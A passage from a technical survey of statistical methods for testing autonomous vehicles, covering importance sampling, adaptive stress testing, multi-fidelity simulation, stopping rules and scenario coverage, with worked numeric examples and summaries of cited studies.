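In practice the flights are not independent, because each new flight is a slightly changed version of an earlier one. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) identifies this as a drawback of subset simulation and combines the method with importance sampling to handle several failure regions. Subset simulation does not require choosing a family of distributions, but it still depends on the score. If the score does not indicate a fault until the system fails, the intermediate groups can move away from the fault. Arief and colleagues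 found no proof that the method is efficient when the dependence between runs is taken into account.

Industry practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use techniques similar to subset simulation in their scenario testing, and they see large numbers of parameters as the main limitation.

### Surrogates that take exposure into account

A surrogate model can also estimate a failure rate. With a Gaussian process, the probability that a case fails is Φ(−μ/σ), and the tester averages this over the exposure distribution. After the braking car's first two runs, the predicted chance of a crash with the obstacle at 50 m was 12% at 12 m/s, 38% at 24 m/s and almost 100% at 30 m/s. If 70% of encounters happen at 12 m/s, 25% at 24 m/s and 5% at 30 m/s, the estimated crash rate is 0.70 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.05 × 1, or about 23%. The true rate is 5%, since the car crashes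 only at 30 m/s. The estimate is too high because the model is still uncertain about the two lower speeds, at which the car does not crash.

Huang and colleagues choose the next run that they expect to change this estimate the most. If we ignore what each run would tell us about other speeds, the expected squared change is the exposure squared, times the probability of failing, times the probability of passing. This is 0.05 at 12 m/s and 0.015 at 24 m/s, so the next run should be at 12 m/s. Choosing the speed with the most uncertain outcome would instead put the run at 24 m/s.

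*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2020) combines a surrogate with importance sampling. Its scenario library is a set of test cases with a high product of exposure and predicted danger. The method draws 90% of the runs from the library and 10% from outside it, so that every case can be selected. In an ordinary library, the predictions come from a standard driver model, which may fail in different cases from the vehicle under test. The adaptive version tests the vehicle, uses a Gaussian process to learn how it differs from the driver model, and updates the library.

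The method was tested on vehicles cutting in ahead of a simulated car, with the gap and the difference in speed as the two parameters. The exposure distribution came from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. Plain sampling needed 190,000 runs to estimate the accident rate to within 20%, a fixed library needed 2,090, and the adaptive library needed 121. Of those 121, 100 were used to update the library and 21 to make the estimate. The adaptive library also needed an average of 121 runs over 100 repeats.

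The comparison overstates the method's advantage for two reasons. Feng and colleagues deliberately chose a driver model that differed clearly from the car, which made the fixed library perform worse. The grid also had only 3,420 combinations. If the simulated car always reacts in the same way, running each combination once and weighting the results by exposure would give the exact rate for the grid, which makes 190,000 runs a weak baseline. Running every combination would not be feasible with more parameters, but Feng and colleagues left that case for later work.

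### Estimates from twenty tests or fewer

On a test track, even 121 runs may be too many. In *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate a crash rate from 5 to 20 cut-ins, which they chose by search rather than at random. They took several driver models with known crash rates and searched for the small set of weighted cases that minimised the largest error across these models. They then used the same cases for every vehicle.

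The table shows the average error as a share of the true crash rate, which is 0.003 per cut-in for the simulated car.

| Method | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 197% | 194% | 188% |
| Evenly spread tests | 113% | 97% | 59% |
| Few-shot testing | 24% | 20% | 13% |

Plain sampling is so inaccurate because 20 random tests usually produce no crash, which gives an estimate of zero. A single crash gives an estimate of 0.05, which is 17 times too high. Plain sampling would need about 13,000 runs to match the average error of the 20 chosen tests. The few-shot errors were larger for the safest of the three cars, at 35% with 5 tests and 23% with 20.

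This accuracy comes from the driver models. Li and colleagues can guarantee a maximum error only if the vehicle's results are a weighted average of the models' results. The cars in their experiment used the same family of driver models with different settings, although their results were not exact weighted averages. A real vehicle might crash because its camera fails in low sun, and cases chosen with those models would be unlikely to reveal that.

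### Adaptive stress testing

The methods above mostly choose a test case before the run begins. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses disturbances during the run, such as errors in where a car perceives another vehicle. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, picks a disturbance at each time step and tries to cause the most likely failure.

Suppose the errors at different steps are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The squared errors sum to 10 for a sequence of ten 1 m errors, and to 16 for a single 4 m error followed by nine perfect readings. The first sequence is therefore about 20 (e³) times as likely. If both cause a crash, the agent should prefer the first.

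Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead, and the agent adds errors to its perceived position. The agent's reward is

- log p(a) at each step, where p(a) is the probability density of the chosen error;
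- 0 if the truck collides;
- −α − c × d if the run ends without a collision, where d is the smallest distance between the vehicles.

Warner and colleagues used α = 5,000 and c = 1,000, so the agent lost 8,000 points at the end of a run that came no closer than 3 m. This penalty pushes the agent towards collisions, while log p(a) discourages implausible errors. In preliminary tests, lowering α from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the share of runs that collided from 96% to 72%, but made the errors in those runs more plausible.

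Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the agent caused a collision in 94.6% of another 300 runs. That figure measures how well the agent learned to cause collisions and doesn't estimate how often the truck would collide, even under the assumed sensor errors. Finding the most likely failure doesn't provide that estimate either, since many less likely failures can together be far more common than the most likely one.

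The agent kept producing variations on one pattern and missed the most likely failures. A second method, which trains a diffusion model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, produced failures that were much more likely and more varied. Only nine of its 300 final runs collided, and the truck could not have avoided four of those collisions by braking. Warner and colleagues also assumed a worst acceptable level of sensor error instead of measuring a real sensor, so they lacked the exposure distribution needed to estimate a failure rate in use.

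A tester can combine stress testing with rate estimation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the cross-entropy method to disturbances that an agent chooses step by step. The agent has to choose at random with known probabilities so that the tester can weight each failing run.

### From one scenario to a whole drive

If the crash probability is 0.0005 per cut-in and cut-ins happen once every ten miles, cut-ins cause 0.00005 crashes per mile. To get the total crash rate per mile, the tester must add the crashes from every other kind of encounter. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) found that existing estimates typically cover particular scenarios instead of the whole operational design domain.

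In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues simulated complete laps of a test site with junctions, roundabouts and other traffic. At critical moments, surrounding vehicles made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers would, and importance sampling corrected for this. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated that the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe would crash 3.01 times per thousand miles, around 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in the area. An earlier study of the same software, *TeraSim* (2025), estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles from about 6,000 laps and reported a rate 2,000 times that of human drivers. Much of the difference between the two ratios comes from the human crash rate used for comparison, which was 1.86 per million miles in the earlier study and 3.00 in the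 later one.

By the newer estimate, Autoware crashes about once every 330 miles, so even plain simulation would soon produce crashes. Importance sampling would help far more with a system as safe as a human driver, for which plain simulation would need about 33 million miles to produce 100 crashes. In both studies, Autoware received the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, so the estimates exclude crashes caused by faulty perception.

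### When the exposure distribution is wrong

Running more simulations does not correct an error in the exposure distribution p(x). A good system fails mostly in unusual conditions, for which testers have the least data. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) measured how much this can matter. They fitted two exposure distributions to the same four parameters of 2,916 cut-ins recorded on German motorways. One used kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump around each recorded case and adds the bumps up. The other used a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution to fit the data.

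The estimated collision probability for the driver model under test was roughly 40 times higher with kernel density estimation than with the flow. The flow fitted data held out from fitting better overall, but was no better for extreme cases, where the collisions occur. De Gelder and colleagues could not determine which estimate was closer to the truth. They repeated the kernel estimate 50 times with all the data, and the results barely varied. Because every repeat used the same data, this spread measured only the error from simulation, which was tiny compared with the uncertainty about exposure.

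Treating parameters as independent can also distort the estimate. Suppose 10% of encounters involve a fast car and 10% involve a near obstacle. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 1% of encounters. If drivers slow down where they cannot see far, the true figure might be 0.2%. A tester who assumed independence would then overestimate crashes from this combination fivefold.

With importance sampling, the tester can easily check the effect of such assumptions by reweighting the same runs for a different exposure distribution. If the dangerous region in the first example has an exposure of 0.002 instead of 0.001, each failure's weight doubles and the estimate rises to 0.001. Reweighting works only if the original runs cover the conditions that the new distribution makes more common.

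Reweighting is harder when other road users respond to the system under test. Other drivers may cut in more often in front of a car that leaves longer gaps than a human driver would, so recorded human traffic may give the wrong frequency of cut-ins. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that such recordings contain no information about how people react to automated vehicles. They used a model of human drivers that reacts to surrounding traffic, but its reactions were still based on human traffic.

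Liu and colleagues checked their traffic model against crash records. It produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and a similar mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the model reproduces crashes between human drivers, but weaker evidence about how people would behave around Autoware, which sometimes stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going. Autoware also crashed several times because it did not slow down for aggressive drivers entering a roundabout. How often that would happen in use depends on how often real drivers would push in front of an automated car, which may differ from how often the simulated drivers did.

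## Combining simulators of different accuracy with real trials

Every result so far also depends on the simulator's fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the real system and its surroundings. A crude simulator may give the driving software the exact position of every other vehicle and compute the car's motion with a simple formula. A more faithful one generates camera images or lidar signals for the software and models the car's physics in detail, so each run takes longer. *SimFusion* paired a crude simulator with a more faithful one for each of two driving systems, and runs in the crude simulator were 1.8 to 4 times faster.

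A tester with a fixed budget can run many crude simulations or a few accurate ones. Crude simulations are especially risky in an adaptive search, which looks for low scores whether they come from a fault in the system or an error in the simulator. Suppose one case in 1,000 really fails, and the crude simulator reports all of these failures but also reports a failure in one in 100 of the other cases. About ten of every eleven reported failures would be false. This share grows as developers fix the system, because real failures become rarer while the simulator's errors remain.

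### A cheap score plus a correction

Instead of choosing one simulator, the tester can use both and model how their scores are related. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the standard form in 2000:

accurate score = ρ × cheap score + correction

The scale factor ρ allows for a low-fidelity score that rises and falls with the high-fidelity score, but by a different amount. One Gaussian process models the low-fidelity score using many low-fidelity runs, and another models the correction using a few high-fidelity runs. This takes fewer high-fidelity runs if the correction varies more smoothly than the score itself.

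Suppose a crude simulator of the braking car leaves out the 0.5 s reaction time. With the obstacle at 50 m and ρ = 1, the scores are:

| Speed | Cheap score | Accurate score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | +25 | +15 | −10 |
| 28 m/s | +1 | −13 | −14 |

The car passes the test at 28 m/s in the crude simulator but actually crashes at that speed. But a straight line through the two corrections gives a correction of −12 at 24 m/s. Adding this to the crude simulator's score of +14 at that speed predicts an accurate score of +2, which is correct. The Gaussian process fitted to the two accurate runs alone predicted +1.1, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

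The example is favourable because the missing reaction distance really is a straight line. Two accurate runs are also too few to determine ρ. Setting ρ to 1.17 with a constant correction of −14.2 fits them equally well, but predicts +33.7 at 12 m/s, where the true score is +35.

### Choosing the case and the simulator together

If the two Gaussian processes are independent, the variance of the accurate simulator's predicted score is ρ² times the variance of the less accurate simulator's score, plus the variance of the correction. A run of the less accurate simulator can remove only the first part, while a run of the accurate one removes both but takes more resources. The tester therefore needs a rule that weighs the reduction in variance against the resources used.

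Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, wanted to estimate an accident rate. They measured the remaining uncertainty as

U = ∫ √(r(x)(1 − r(x))) p(x) dx

where r(x) is the predicted probability that case x fails and p(x) is the exposure distribution. For each case and each simulator, the rule assumes that the new run will return the predicted score, calculates how much U would fall, and divides by the cost of the run. It picks the combination with the highest result.

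Here is one such choice, with invented numbers. A low-accuracy run uses 1 unit of the test budget and a high-accuracy run uses 10. Case A is near the predicted boundary, with a predicted score of +1 m and standard deviations of 4 m for the low-accuracy score and 3 m for the correction. Case B is predicted to be safer, at +15 m, but it has few runs nearby, and its standard deviations are 12 m and 5 m. The example assumes that ρ is 1 and that the two cases are equally common, and it ignores what a run would reveal about other cases.

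| Next run | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap run of A | 0.494 | 0.483 | 0.011 |
| Accurate run of A | 0.494 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Cheap run of B | 0.330 | 0.037 | 0.293 |
| Accurate run of B | 0.330 | 0 | 0.033 |

The rule picks the low-fidelity run of B, which is enough to show that B almost certainly passes. If the result is as predicted, the next choice is the high-fidelity run of A. A low-fidelity run of A would hardly help, because the correction alone could turn a pass into a failure. It would be worth choosing over the high-fidelity run only if it used about 1/45 of the resources.

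### How much a cheap level saves

Gong and colleagues tested the rule on the same 414,770 recorded cut-ins that Feng and colleagues used for their scenario library. They simulated the automated car with a standard formula for how a driver follows another vehicle. The accurate model calculated the car's motion every 0.2 s, and the less accurate models did so at longer intervals. An accurate run counted as 1 unit of computation, and a less accurate run counted as proportionally less. The last column shows the computation needed for at least 70% of the repeated campaigns to come within 10% of the true accident rate.

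| Time step of cheap model | Error in accident rate from cheap model alone | Cheap runs for the cost of one accurate run | Cheap runs chosen per accurate run | Cost of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap model | – | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 s | 8% | 2.5 | 6.6 | 42 |
| 1 s | 19% | 5 | 6.2 | 38 |
| 2 s | 25% | 10 | 8.2 | 39 |
| 5 s | 217% | 25 | 4.1 | over 60 |

The three better low-fidelity models halved the computation required. With the 1 s model, the campaign needed roughly 18 high-fidelity runs and 100 low-fidelity ones, instead of 82 high-fidelity runs. The high-fidelity runs clustered at the failure boundary, as expected from the example with case A, while the low-fidelity runs were scattered.

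Using the crudest model did not clearly save resources, although its runs needed the fewest. It showed accidents in a region where there were none, and because the campaign began with 200 of its runs, the surrogate started out badly wrong. The rule then chose fewer low-accuracy runs than it did with any other model. Testers should therefore compare a few results from the crude and accurate simulators before running a large batch on the crude one.

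This was an easy test, with two parameters and two versions of one formula. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, tried a similar rule at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. They had 44,911 recorded stretches of driving and 32 simulated continuations of each. The accurate score used all 32 continuations, and the less accurate score used five, which took 5/32 of the computation. The team set the threshold so that 1% of the stretches failed. Each method could use the equivalent of 50 accurate evaluations to fit a surrogate, which then guided the selection of a final sample of about 2,250 stretches. The table shows what share of all failing stretches each method's final sample included.

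| How the method chose evaluations for the surrogate | Accurate level only | Both levels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37% | 46% |
| By the rule | 39% | 51% |

Purely random sampling without a surrogate found 5%. Adding the less accurate level helped more here than using the selection rule. The rule helped more with the precision of the estimated failure rate. With the accurate level only, it cut the variance to about a sixth, and adding the less accurate level made little further difference.

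The accurate level can also be a physical experiment. *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses simulation data in a two-level model to speed up physical experiments, though its purpose is to tune a vehicle's controller rather than find failures.

### When simulators disagree

Separate simulators can differ much less predictably than two versions of one model. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, review studies that repeated driving tests in a second simulator and report that these studies mostly could not reproduce the original results. In their own example, a lane-keeping neural network drove the same 70 m road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

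*SimFusion* compared the verdicts of a crude and a faithful simulator on 592 scenarios. The two agreed on 78.5% of them for Autoware Mini, a small open-source driving system, and on 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all the agreement was on passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. The published error rates imply that two unrelated simulators with the same failure rates would have agreed about 78% of the time for Autoware Mini and 67% for FrenetiX. The crude simulator's verdict was therefore almost useless for predicting the faithful one's.

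*SimFusion* trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether a crude simulator and a faithful one will agree. It uses the crude simulator when they are likely to agree and the faithful one otherwise. Its searches found an average of 156 failures that the faithful simulator confirmed, compared with 74 in the same time for searches that used only the faithful simulator. They also ran the faithful simulator 31% fewer times.

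The classifier probably accounts for only part of the improvement. *SimFusion*'s advantage over a version that chose the simulator at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. At face value, random switching alone would have found about twice as many failures as the faithful simulator. Using only the crude simulator, however, worked badly. In a cut-in scenario, six searches totalling about 3,700 crude runs produced no confirmed failures.

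Sorokin and colleagues propose MultiSim, which runs every test in two simulators as it searches for roads where the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both, and by similar amounts. To check the results, they re-ran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane every time.

On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then swaps their tests, and 47% for searches in one simulator. The choice of simulators mattered more than the method. The share of valid failures was 99% for BeamNG with Donkey but 55% for BeamNG with Udacity. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that Udacity's car steers less sharply, which would cause failures that the other simulators do not show.

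MultiSim produced fewer false alarms than the single-simulator searches. Its best pair of simulators found only about as many valid failures, though, and took longer to find the first one (2.4 hours, compared with 1.3 to 1.5). The validity check was also somewhat stricter for the single-simulator searches, whose failures had to recur in all five re-runs in each of two other simulators.

Agreement between simulators also doesn't prove that a fault is real. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics, so they may share errors. If only the most accurate simulator reproduces a real fault, a search that keeps only the faults simulators agree on will discard it.

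### Runs that change their outcome

A test can also pass on one run and fail on the next in the same simulator. Sorokin and colleagues cite timing problems between the driving software and the simulator as one cause. When they drove 16 roads ten times each in every simulator, the car's largest distance from the lane centre varied by up to 0.7 m. A distance of more than 2.2 m counted as a failure, so this variation could change only results near that limit.

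Extra runs are therefore best divided unevenly among cases. To estimate a failure rate, a tester usually learns more by running many cases once than by repeating a few, because each new case also shows how results vary between cases. Repeats are worthwhile when the verdict on a particular case matters. Suppose random noise gives the braking car's score a standard deviation of 3 m. At 20 m/s, where the score averages +15, one run is enough. At 24 m/s, where it averages +2, the tester needs nine runs for that average to be two standard errors above zero. Even then, the average doesn't show that the car crashes in about a quarter of runs, so the tester should report that share too.

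The number of repeats also depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires:

- 5 runs if the case fails half the time;
- 9 runs if it fails 30% of the time;
- 29 runs if it fails 10% of the time.

Requiring a failure to recur in every re-run risks discarding cases that fail often but not always. A case that fails in 90% of runs has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five runs, so MultiSim's check would often reject it as invalid. The requirement is reasonable for comparing search methods, but a developer would want to know about such a case. Sorokin and colleagues recommend trying different numbers of re-runs before the main campaign.

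Sinha and colleagues offer a neater solution by treating five repeats as a fast, less accurate simulator and 32 repeats as a slower, more accurate one. The rule that weighs information against computing time then also determines which cases should get more repeats.

Another approach pools evidence from similar cases. Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, learns rules that predict whether a test will pass or fail from its inputs, such as speed and traffic. The tester keeps a rule only if enough of the matching training runs (for example, 80%) had the predicted outcome, so one run with a changed outcome has little effect. Jodat reports that inconsistent verdicts in the training data barely affected the results.

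### From large batches to a few accurate tests

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) builds the trade between quantity and accuracy into a cycle:

1. Start with a small part of the system, such as a target detector and its camera, and test it in large batches at low fidelity.
2. Use the results to find the limits of its performance, and drop conditions where it is already known to fail or to succeed easily.
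3. Run a few high-fidelity tests in the most informative conditions that remain.
4. If the results match, add more components or a wider range of conditions and begin again.
5. If they don't match, find and repair the flaw in the low-fidelity model, then repeat the affected tests.

Testing becomes more accurate in stages. It starts with simulations that run faster than real time, then moves to the computer that the system will use, to check whether it decides quickly enough. Testers later run a real vehicle against simulated targets, then in planned situations on a closed track, and finally in realistic exercises.

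Repairing the model takes more work than learning a correction, but it can also improve predictions far from any accurate run, where a learned correction is little more than a guess. The guidebook recommends analysing real and simulated results together to see where they differ, and comparing their spread as well as their averages. It gives no threshold for how large a mismatch should be before the model is repaired.

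The second step also has a weakness, because the tester drops any condition under which the crude model shows the system succeeding easily. If the crude model is wrong about that condition, no accurate test will reveal the mistake. The remedy, as with a surrogate that misses a failure region, is to run some tests at random, including some under the dropped conditions.

### Confirming failures and passes on a track

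To confirm a simulated failure, the tester can repeat it in a second simulator, then stage it on a track with a soft target in place of the obstacle. Gong and colleagues also mention a set-up in which a real car on a track reacts to simulated traffic, which lets testers stage dangerous encounters without putting a second vehicle on the track.

A car that fails in simulation may pass on the track even if the simulator is accurate, because the surface or speed differed from the plan, as the currents did in the underwater trials that Mullins describes. The tester should measure the actual conditions and simulate the case again with those values. Chance also affects the results, so a small number of trials leaves a wide margin of error. If eight of ten randomly chosen simulated failures recur on the track, the share of all simulated failures that would recur could be anywhere from about 44% to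 97%.

Simulated passes are harder to confirm than simulated failures because there are so many of them and each trial checks only one. They can also often be wrong. *SimFusion* reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the crude simulator, this time in the faithful one. In the emergency-braking scenario 20% failed, and with FrenetiX 16% did. These samples came from searches directed towards dangerous scenarios, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary driving. However, real trials might have revealed further failures that the faithful simulator missed.

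If a system passes 60 track tests chosen at random from the scenarios it passed in simulation, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the simulator's passes are wrong. That is far too weak for a system that is allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. More simulation also won't reveal a fault that the simulator cannot represent, such as a camera blinded by low sun.

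A tester learns more from a passing track trial by comparing its score with the simulator's than by comparing only the pass/fail verdicts. Suppose the simulator predicts that the braking car will stop 15 m short of the obstacle from 20 m/s, and on the track it stops 9 m short. Both results are passes, but the simulator has overstated the gap by 6 m. If it makes the same error at 24 m/s, where it predicts a gap of 2 m, the real car would crash.

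## Deciding when enough tests have been run

If a test campaign ends without a failure, the system may be safe, or the runs may have missed its faults. How far the tester can rule out missed faults depends on how the runs were chosen and why the campaign stopped. This is simplest to calculate when every run is chosen at random.

### Counting clean random runs

Suppose a system fails in a share p of encounters, and the tester draws n encounters at random from the exposure distribution. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs to make a clean result unlikely at that rate:

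0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

A tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 runs. Dividing three by the failure rate gives almost the same answers.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
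| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a scenario with 400 parameters needs no more random runs than one with two.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the system. If many systems all failed in exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters, about 5% of them would complete 2,995 runs without a failure. A good system can also fail the test. One that fails in 1 in 2,000 encounters has a 22% chance of completing the runs without a failure, and one that fails in 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance. To allow for this, a tester can plan to permit one failure, which raises the number of runs to 4,742.

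The formula also works for scores. Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, use it to bound the worst performance of software that adjusts itself while it runs, such as a web service that switches between servers. They write it as (1 − ε)ⁿ = β, where ε is the chance that another random test would give a worse result than any so far, and 1 − β is the confidence. If the lowest of 2,995 random scores on a car is +2 m, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of encounters leave a gap of 2 m or more. One of their example claims is that a service recovers from a server failure within 42 seconds in 97% of cases, with 95% confidence. By the formula, that would take 99 random tests.

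### What the calculation takes for granted

The claim holds only under these conditions:

- Every run is a random draw from the exposure distribution.
- The runs are independent, so one result does not affect the next.
- The tester fixes the number of runs beforehand.
- The system under test does not change during the campaign.
- The simulator and the pass/fail rule give the right verdict.

Mandrioli and Maggio warn that fixing an input that varies in real use gives results that do not apply there, while randomising more than necessary makes the bound too pessimistic. They add that tests on a continuously running system may not be independent, and suggest leaving a delay between them.

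Adaptive testing breaks the first two conditions. Suppose the braking car's operational design domain includes only obstacles at 75 m or more, so the car always stops in time when its brakes work. Its lowest score is then +3.75, at 30 m/s with the obstacle at 75 m, and a search for low scores will place most of its runs near those values. If a software fault disables the brakes between 10 and 11 m/s, and 5% of encounters happen at those speeds, the search could make 2,995 runs without a failure, while 59 random runs would have a 95% chance of finding the fault. The tester therefore can't infer the failure rate from a plain count of passes in an adaptive search. If the adaptive method chose its runs with known probabilities, the tester can still use them by weighting them as in importance sampling.

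Deciding when to stop based on the results breaks the third condition. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 2,995 passes in a row from almost any system. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, this takes about 19,000 runs on average.

A less obvious version of this mistake is to recalculate the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as results come in and stop once it drops below 1 in 1,000. With no failures this happens after 2,995 runs, with one failure after 4,742, and with four after about 9,150. Each of these bounds would be valid if the tester had chosen that number of runs in advance. But a tester who will continue through as many as four failures gives a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 about a 12% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

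Fixing the software after a failure justifies starting a new count, because the result is a different system. But the more versions are tested, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. If 20 successive versions all fail in 1 in 1,000 encounters and each gets its own 2,995 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes its runs without a failure and passes.

Stopping early is harmless when the plan permits no failures and a run has failed, since the remaining runs could not change the verdict.

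### Bounds that allow constant checking

Testers naturally look at results as they arrive, so it helps to have a bound that remains valid however often they look. One way is to keep a running product. The tester picks the failure rate to rule out, p, and a lower rate q that the system might plausibly achieve. The product starts at 1, and each run multiplies it by

- (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a pass;
- q/p after a failure.

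If the true failure rate is p, these factors average 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is higher, the product tends to shrink. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, no matter how long the tester continues. The tester can therefore check after every run and stop when the product reaches 20, with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Abraham Wald built his sequential test of the 1940s on the same kind of product.

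For p = 0.001 and q = 0.0002, each pass multiplies the product by about 1.0008, so a campaign with no failures reaches 20 after 3,743 runs, 25% more than the fixed plan needs. In return, a failure no longer ends the campaign. It multiplies the product by 0.2, and about 2,011 further passes make up for it.

Setting q to zero gives the original rule. The product then reaches 20 after 2,995 passes, but a single failure reduces it to zero permanently. The best q depends on how often the tester expects the system to fail, and the tester has to choose it before seeing the results it will be applied to.

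Repeating the calculation for every possible p gives a range of failure rates that the results have not yet ruled out. Statisticians call the series of ranges computed after each run a confidence sequence, because the ranges are all valid simultaneously. Testers therefore do not need to fix the number of runs in advance, but the runs must still be random draws and the system must stay the same.

### Coverage as a reason to stop

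A tester can also stop when the runs have covered enough of the operational design domain. This requires a list of things to cover, and the result depends heavily on what the list includes.

A tester can measure coverage by dividing the braking car's speed and distance ranges into four bands each and counting the bands used for each parameter. The two Latin hypercube samples described earlier both score 100% on this measure, yet one contained a crash and the other had only passes. If the tester instead counts combinations of a speed band and a distance band, both samples cover only 4 out of 16.

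Covering all 16 cells would still leave gaps inside them. In the cell for speeds of 20 to 25 m/s and distances of 40 to 60 m, about 19% of cases fail, but a single run at 22 m/s and 55 m passes with a score of +13.75 and marks the cell as covered.

With more parameters, testers often measure t-way coverage, the share of all combinations of levels of any t parameters that appear in at least one run. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) presents a test framework built in CARLA. It varies eight weather and road-surface parameters, such as fog density and friction, with six levels each, and how two cars meet at a T-junction, in 12 ways. Coverage depends heavily on t, as shown in the last column below, which gives the average coverage from 100 random runs if every level were equally likely.

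| What must appear in at least one run | Number of items | Covered by 100 random runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of every factor | 60 | almost 100% |
| Every combination of two levels | 1,584 | 87% |
| Every combination of three levels | 24,192 | 29% |
| Every complete combination | about 20 million | 0.0005% |

All four rows describe the same 100 runs, so a coverage figure means little without its definition.

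Tahir and Alexander use situation coverage, where a situation is the starting configuration of a run. Their generator counts how often it has used each level and is most likely to pick the least-used ones. This keeps the counts nearly even while leaving some randomness. They compared it with random generation by putting three faults, one at a time, into a simple driving system with a single camera. Each cell shows the number of crashes in 100 runs.

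| Fault in the driving system | Random generation | Situation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 | 30 |
| Ignores a car unless the detector is at least 95% sure | 69 | 58 |
| Ignores a car unless it is in the exact centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Ignores a car until it is extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Covering the situations evenly triggered the faults no more often than random generation did. The largest gap, 69 crashes against 58, is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander see the benefit of even coverage as a fairer test of each junction situation, since random generation gave some so few runs that their crash rates were erratic, sometimes 100%. But 100 runs spread over 12 situations is only about eight each. If three out of eight runs crash, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, so covering all 12 situations still gives little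 information about any one of them.

### Measuring coverage on real roads

Recorded driving has no list of parameter settings, so the events in it must first be labelled. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does this automatically. It is trained to recognise 68 types of traffic conflict, such as one car turning across another's path. The types come from a large US study of human drivers. The model uses features that the car's own perception software has already computed, which avoids processing the camera images again.

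An expert-designed automated annotator labelled 10,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of automated cars. The team trained a vision-language model on 8,000 of these scenes, then used it to label another 80,000 for training SCOUT. SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80 on the remaining 2,000 scenes, and the vision-language model had 0.84. The F1 score combines the share of conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that are real. SCOUT took an average of 7.3 seconds, compared with 69.4 for the vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

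The scores measure agreement with the automated annotator, so the annotator's mistakes count as correct answers. False alarms also affect coverage more than the average scores suggest. If a conflict occurs in 1 scene in 10,000 and SCOUT wrongly reports it in 1 in 1,000, then 90,000 scenes would yield about nine real examples and 90 false ones. The conflict could look well covered even though the fleet had rarely encountered it.

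A tester can use SCOUT to decide where to look next but not when to stop, because Yildiz and colleagues set no target for how many examples of each type are enough. The labels also record what the car encountered but not whether the software handled it well, and every car in the fleet had a safety driver.

Full coverage of any such list can also leave conditions untested, because a condition missing from the list does not lower the score. The method mentioned earlier reached 100% coverage by its own measure but still had an 8% error in the failure boundary.

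### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

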